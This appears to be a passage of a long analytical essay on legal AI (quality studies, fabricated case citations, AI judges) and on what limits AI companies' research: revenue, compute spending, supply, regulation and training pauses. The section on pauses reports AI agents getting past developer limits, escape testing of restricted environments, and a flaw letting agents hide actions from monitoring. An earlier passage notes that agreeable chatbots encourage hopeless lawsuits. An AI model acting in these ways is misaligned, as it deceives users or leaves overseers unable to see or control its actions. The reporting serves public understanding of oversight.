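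LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them. A summary on TGStat, a directory of Telegram channels, gives the significant performance gains as 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview, but does not separate quality from speed. An earlier trial with GPT-4 found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

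Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested newer tools on about 100 students in 2026. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Students who used AI early in the work also did better later without it, so it apparently helped them understand the law. Experienced lawyers might gain less than these students did on set exercises. But o1-preview is far behind current models, so the 2025 results probably understate what AI can do now.

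Average quality matters less in court than in an exam, because one false statement can ruin a document. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Rev's *Colorado AI Rules for Lawyers* describes a lawsuit in which lawyers later relied on invented cases. Within a year they submitted a second faulty document, which presented a lower court's opinion as an appeals court precedent, and the judge fined one of them a further $5,000. In January 2026 Colorado changed its legal ethics rules to address AI.

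Nobody knows how common such errors are, since courts find only some of them. Good tools may already make fewer than people do. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) claims that Vincent invented less material in the 2025 trial than the students did, though vLex sells Vincent. A program can check whether a case exists, so invented cases should become rare once lawyers routinely use such programs. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read and understand it. Garfield avoids most of this risk because it doesn't suggest case law.

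### Why cheaper drafting may not make justice cheaper

Curl and colleagues argue that even excellent legal AI would not automatically make it cheaper to win a case. Clients want an outcome, such as a favourable settlement, and the documents lawyers produce help achieve it only if they are better than the other side's or too expensive for the other side to answer.

Suppose each side in a business dispute files 20 documents that cost $1,000 each to prepare, and AI cuts the cost to $200. If both still file 20, each saves $16,000. But if one side files 100 to wear down its opponent, and the opponent answers every one, each side spends $20,000 again. Neither is closer to winning, and the judge has 200 documents to read instead of 40.

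Something like this may have happened when companies began to store documents on computers. Better search tools should have made it cheaper to exchange evidence before a trial, but there was much more to search. Lawyers could demand huge numbers of files, or bury the important ones among thousands of others. In a survey of very large American companies, average litigation costs in major cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that this doesn't prove computers caused the increase. The argument applies less to work without an opponent, such as writing a will, and judges can impose page limits.

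The courts are harder to speed up. Yonathan Arbel, a legal scholar, roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 2,000, its backlog grows by 1,000 cases a year. After three years, a new case waits three years for its turn. Judges then become the scarce input that limits everything else, as in the economists' argument about tasks that machines can't do. Arbel calculates that moving all American spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%.

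### People who have no lawyer

The arms race matters much less to people who never had legal help. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose because they don't respond, although many of the claims have no merit. Debt collectors already use software to file lawsuits cheaply and in large numbers. If a chatbot helps a defendant file the right form on time, the court may have more work, but it might also reject a claim that would otherwise have succeeded unopposed. It would be unfair to save judges' time by leaving these defendants unable to respond.

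Many people already use AI this way. Courtroom5, which helps people represent themselves in court, has served tens of thousands, and Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Detection software can misjudge who wrote a text, but the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

If Nippon's account is true, Dela Torre's case shows what can go wrong. Her lawyer told her she had no case, which was useful advice even though she didn't want it. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users may encourage hopeless lawsuits, which other people then have to pay to answer. A legal chatbot should therefore have to pass tests in which the right answer is to tell the user to give up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help* also quotes a warning that AI will widen the gap between rich and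 poor if only rich clients and their lawyers can afford the best tools.

### Whether a judge has to be human

Courts could clear their backlogs by letting AI decide cases. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges, partly because the US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts and partly because AI makes mistakes and its owners might influence it. There is also a moral objection, which would remain even if AI never made a mistake. It can be set out in steps:

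1. A verdict uses the power of the state to take away someone's money or freedom.
2. The state may do this only if some person answers for the decision, by giving reasons and facing consequences for deciding badly.
3. A machine can't answer for a decision, because it has nothing to lose.
4. No one else can answer for the machine's decision, because neither its developer nor the officials who bought it considered the case.
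5. A person must therefore make the decision.

Hardly anyone disputes that a verdict uses the power of the state, but judges face fewer consequences than the argument suggests. American federal judges normally keep their jobs for life, and people who lose in court can't sue them for a bad ruling. Litigants' main protections are the judge's written reasons and the chance to appeal. A machine can also write reasons, although they may not explain how it reached its decision. The argument's weakest step is the claim that no one else can answer for the machine. A court could appoint a judge to take responsibility for a system's rulings, much as solicitors do at Garfield, and to rehear any case that either side appeals.

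Suppose a builder wants £800 for a fence, and the customer refuses to pay because it fell down. Both agree to let an AI system decide from their photographs and messages. It rules the next day, and either side then has a month to ask for a new hearing before a human judge. If the ruling was wrong, the loser can get the money back, and if either side asks for a hearing, a person will be responsible for the final decision. The argument for requiring a human decision therefore gives little reason to make them wait a year for a judge.

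It would be different if the customer had never agreed or had ignored the claim. Someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit probably won't appeal either, so the right to a human hearing wouldn't protect them in practice. Some American courts already handle debt cases in "judgeless courtrooms" with loose standards of evidence. An AI system that checked whether the collector had proved the debt might be an improvement, but a person should still review the case before anyone takes part of the debtor's wages.

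The argument is much stronger for a prison sentence. The defendant hasn't agreed to the process, and no appeal can give back a year in prison. A sentence also expresses a community's condemnation, and many people think only a member of the community can express it. They may also want the person deciding whether to show mercy to understand what it is like to lose one's freedom. American law already reflects some of this reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but not to let that estimate determine the sentence.

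Insisting on a human judge could lead to more wrongful convictions. If human judges wrongly convicted 20 people in every 1,000 trials and an AI system wrongly convicted 10, requiring a human decision would send ten more innocent people to prison for every 1,000 trials. A court could avoid some of these errors by having the judge decide first, then read the system's opinion and explain any disagreement in writing. A judge who saw the system's opinion first might stop looking for mistakes, as many radiologists apparently did with mammograms.

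### Temporary barriers and lasting choices

A barrier is probably temporary if its supporters would give it up once machines were good enough. The rules on legal advice should be temporary in this sense, because their stated purpose is to protect clients from incompetence. They may still last for many years, since lawyers have money at stake and considerable influence over the rules, as Utah's retreat shows. Liability should be easier to settle, because once there are good records of how often a system makes mistakes, a company or an insurer can agree to pay for them and include the cost in the price.

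The demand for a human judge in criminal cases is more likely to last. Many of its supporters don't base it on machine errors, so better test results wouldn't change their minds. A society could keep human judges indefinitely and pay for more of them, as it pays for juries even though a judge alone would be cheaper.

People's preferences are easier to test in small disputes. Curl and colleagues suggest offering AI arbitration, alongside the ordinary courts, to those who freely choose it. Some legal scholars think American law already allows this, while another argues that it doesn't, because the arbitration statute refers to arbitrators as "he or they". If people still chose a human when the wait and the price were the same, that would be evidence of a real preference for human decisions. A court could measure the strength of that preference by gradually lengthening the wait for a human and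 counting how many people switched to AI.

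## Whether society's limits slow the AI companies themselves

Rules about who may practise medicine or law do little to slow AI research directly, because a company needs no licence to run agents on its own computers. But it needs money from customers and investors. It also needs chips, buildings and electricity, which depend on other firms and on people who live near the building sites. Finally, its managers and the law must allow it to keep training its models and using them for research.

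### How customers pay for research

The software loop works with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better models raise output and the extra income pays for more compute to train better models. Growth also produces more training data. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue, so the loop can run inside a company long before AI has much effect on the economy. If customers adopt its models slowly, the company earns less and can buy fewer chips for research.

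In this model, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1: the software loop, a loop from income to training compute and data, and a loop from income to the compute that experiments and AI researchers use. Acceleration could therefore sustain itself with help from the two income loops even if the software loop is too weak on its own.

The loop that runs through training compute is the easiest to estimate. It would sustain itself, even without better algorithms, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised a company's budget by more than about 15%, the same threshold as before. Anthropic earned 14 times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its models gained about 16 points over a slightly longer period. That is roughly 16% per point (ln 14 ÷ 16). OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter, which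 is only about 7% per point if its models improved as much.

Anthropic's figure probably overstates the loop. Some of the growth came from taking business from rivals, and some came from customers finding new uses for models they already had. The threshold also assumes that chip prices don't rise as companies buy more chips. AI companies still get much of their money from investors, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay.

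### Revenue and spending in 2026

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because they come from the October prospectus for its first public sale of shares, and a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

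OpenAI's figures are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the $10 billion in its title to an unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. The same article puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, but the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from more than 140% to about 47%.

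Estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a year, need even more caution. A September report put it near $70 billion. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) reports that the estimate was revised to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. The lower figure fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure had not grown in two months and that the company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter.

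The two companies therefore depend on investors to very different degrees. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion at OpenAI, more than its revenue, and $567 million at Anthropic. But Anthropic has made agreements worth up to $807 billion for chips, data centres and computing over the coming decade, though some are conditional. Spread evenly, that would be about $81 billion a year, compared with annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so Anthropic could suffer if a few of them spent less. However, it has a large reserve, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

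Most of the data centres belong to larger companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. These totals are fairly reliable because they come from the companies' financial reports, although some of the money goes on things other than AI. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of $207 billion for the quarter.

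This spending now exceeds what three of the four companies bring in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 and a shortfall of $45.2 billion a year later. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results. They can still borrow or sell shares, and Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be about 60% more than in 2026, so even this high forecast implies slower growth than the recent 84%.

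### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much such a slowdown would delay AI. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only as fast as experiment compute allows. If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in the same way every year, then

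growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises with 1% more training compute. λ/β is the return on research effort, with experiment compute as the only kind of effort. All three are constants, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same algorithms, so compute was the main difference. The horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the model predicts, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

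They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

The next table applies the same rule to more recent figures: growth in worldwide AI computing capacity of about 3.3-fold a year, the 84% growth in spending, and a horizon that doubles every three months. It assumes that everything except spending stays the same.

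| Change in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Time for the horizon to double | Time to go from one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 84% | 3.3 times | 3 months | 13 months |
| Up 60% | 2.9 times | 3.4 months | 15 months |
| No change | 1.8 times | 6 months | 27 months |
| Down by a third | 1.2 times | 20 months | more than 7 years |

A slowdown in spending on the scale that Bank of America expects would hardly delay AI, but a fall in spending could delay it by years. The table overstates the delay from a sudden fall, because companies would keep the chips they had already bought.

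Recent trends give good reason to doubt the rule itself. Until 2025, OpenAI's compute and the horizon both doubled about every seven months. Since then, the horizon has doubled about every three months, while the world's stock of AI compute still doubles about every seven. Unless the leading companies' own research compute has grown much faster than the world's, something else has sped up progress. It could be new training methods or the work of AI agents, neither of which the formula includes.

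The model also assumes that researchers, human or artificial, have no effect on how fast algorithms improve, which rules out the software loop. Its forecast therefore depends on thinking being unable to replace experiments. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a milder forecast, in which limits on compute would slow growth in the time horizon "somewhat" and companies would make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms.

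### Chips, buildings and neighbours

AI companies that can afford more compute may still have to wait for suppliers to deliver it. An AI chip needs fast memory beside its processor, and three companies make most of that memory. They take years to build a new factory, so a memory shortage can limit the supply of chips even when there are plenty of processors. A data centre needs as much electricity as a city, and its owner may wait years for a connection to the grid. Some companies install their own gas turbines to avoid that wait, but turbines also have a long queue of buyers.

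Late deliveries already restrict spending a little. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other firms delivered computing capacity late. Google says it cannot meet demand for its data centres. Both companies had the money, which suggests that the limit is physical. But it is still a weak limit if the world's computing capacity can more than triple in a year.

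Local opposition has also stopped some data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by *The Economist* that at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local people objected. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. The four largest spenders invest that much in about five weeks, and a company that loses one site can often build at another. Opposition would slow research much more if it spread from towns to whole states, or if it blocked the power lines that several data centres need.

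### Pauses in training

A company's own managers can stop research much faster than society's limits can. In September 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after several incidents in which AI agents got past the limits their developers had set. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October. The pause also covered the use of these models inside the company, so it interrupted the research they were doing.

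During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the faults they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked this.

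The eleven-day pause took up 3% of a year. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, and the two pauses together come to about 7% of a year. The actual delay was probably shorter, because people could keep planning experiments and some of the work continued. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its prospectus.

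The companies chose these pauses and decided when to end them. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader measures: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if its competitors do. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

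### Laws on models that stay inside the company

Laws on advanced AI mostly apply when a company releases a model, but a company can automate its research with a model it never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far the main laws covered such internal use as of January 2026.

| Law | What it requires for internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
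| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general safety plan and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of risks every three months, and incident reports within 15 days | No independent check, and no register of the companies it covers |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration every two years | No independent check, and no protection for whistleblowers |

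The European law applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", which seems to include internal research assistants, though the law doesn't name them. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to develop commercial models should not qualify. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also argues that the law's wording allows a broad reading, which no court has tested.

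California and New York both require large developers to assess risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A company might give a model to a few researchers in January, train it on company code in February and use it to run most experiments by March. Each change might look minor on its own, and the company largely decides which changes to disclose. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

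These laws require companies to write plans and reports, but not to get a regulator's permission before handing research over to AI, so they barely slow the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by twenty-two researchers, argues that the reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to measure. It calls for companies to report measures such as the share of research contributions that AI produces. Without this information, a government could not tell when to intervene.

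### Whether to slow down on purpose

People who want to slow AI research argue that some defences can't keep up with it. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. Faster research also leaves people less time to notice that an AI system is pursuing the wrong goals, and such a system might pass its faults on to the models it helps to build. If progress became ten times faster, AI would gain ten years' worth of new capabilities, at today's pace, during the year it took to solve a safety problem.

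Slowing down also delays medical treatments and other benefits, and it gives careless developers time to catch up with careful ones. A company that is three months ahead of its rivals can pause for at most three months without losing its lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, so it has a strong reason not to pause alone for long. Governments face the same problem. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose its lead in military uses of AI as well as in business.

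The argument from competition is strong against a long pause by one company but weak against a joint pause, because if every leading developer stopped for six months, their ranking would stay the same. However, each would have to trust the others to stop. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably check a limit on the biggest training runs. They would find it much harder to detect a few thousand agents looking for better algorithms on chips that a company uses to serve its customers. A limit on training compute would therefore work well unless agents can replace large experiments with reasoning.

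A long pause might also delay progress by less than its full length. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they could start much larger training runs afterwards and recover some of the lost progress. An agreement would have to limit chip purchases too, or companies would have to use the time for safety work that requires a long pause. Short pauses to repair a known fault don't raise these problems. OpenAI lost little from its eleven-day pause, and its agents found real weaknesses.

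### Which limit would act first

Managers or a government can stop research within a day. Investors take longer to have an effect, because companies sign contracts for chips and buildings years ahead. The fall in technology shares came in the same week as plans to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter. A shortage of power or memory develops even more slowly, and takes the longest to end because someone has to build a power line or a factory.

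Each limit would leave different evidence. If money ran short, companies would cancel orders that suppliers were ready to fill, and OpenAI would probably do so before Anthropic because its losses are larger. If supply ran short, companies would fail to spend their budgets, as Microsoft did on a small scale, and chip rental prices would rise. If permission were the limit, trained models or chips would sit unused for months rather than days. By the end of 2026 there were only small signs of any of these limits.

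Even a clear shortage of compute would not prove that research had slowed. For that, the world's computing capacity would have to grow much more slowly than 3.3-fold a year, and algorithms would have to improve more slowly soon afterwards, as Whitfill and colleagues predict. If algorithms instead kept improving at the old rate for a year or two, limits on money and buildings would constrain AI research much less than they appear to.
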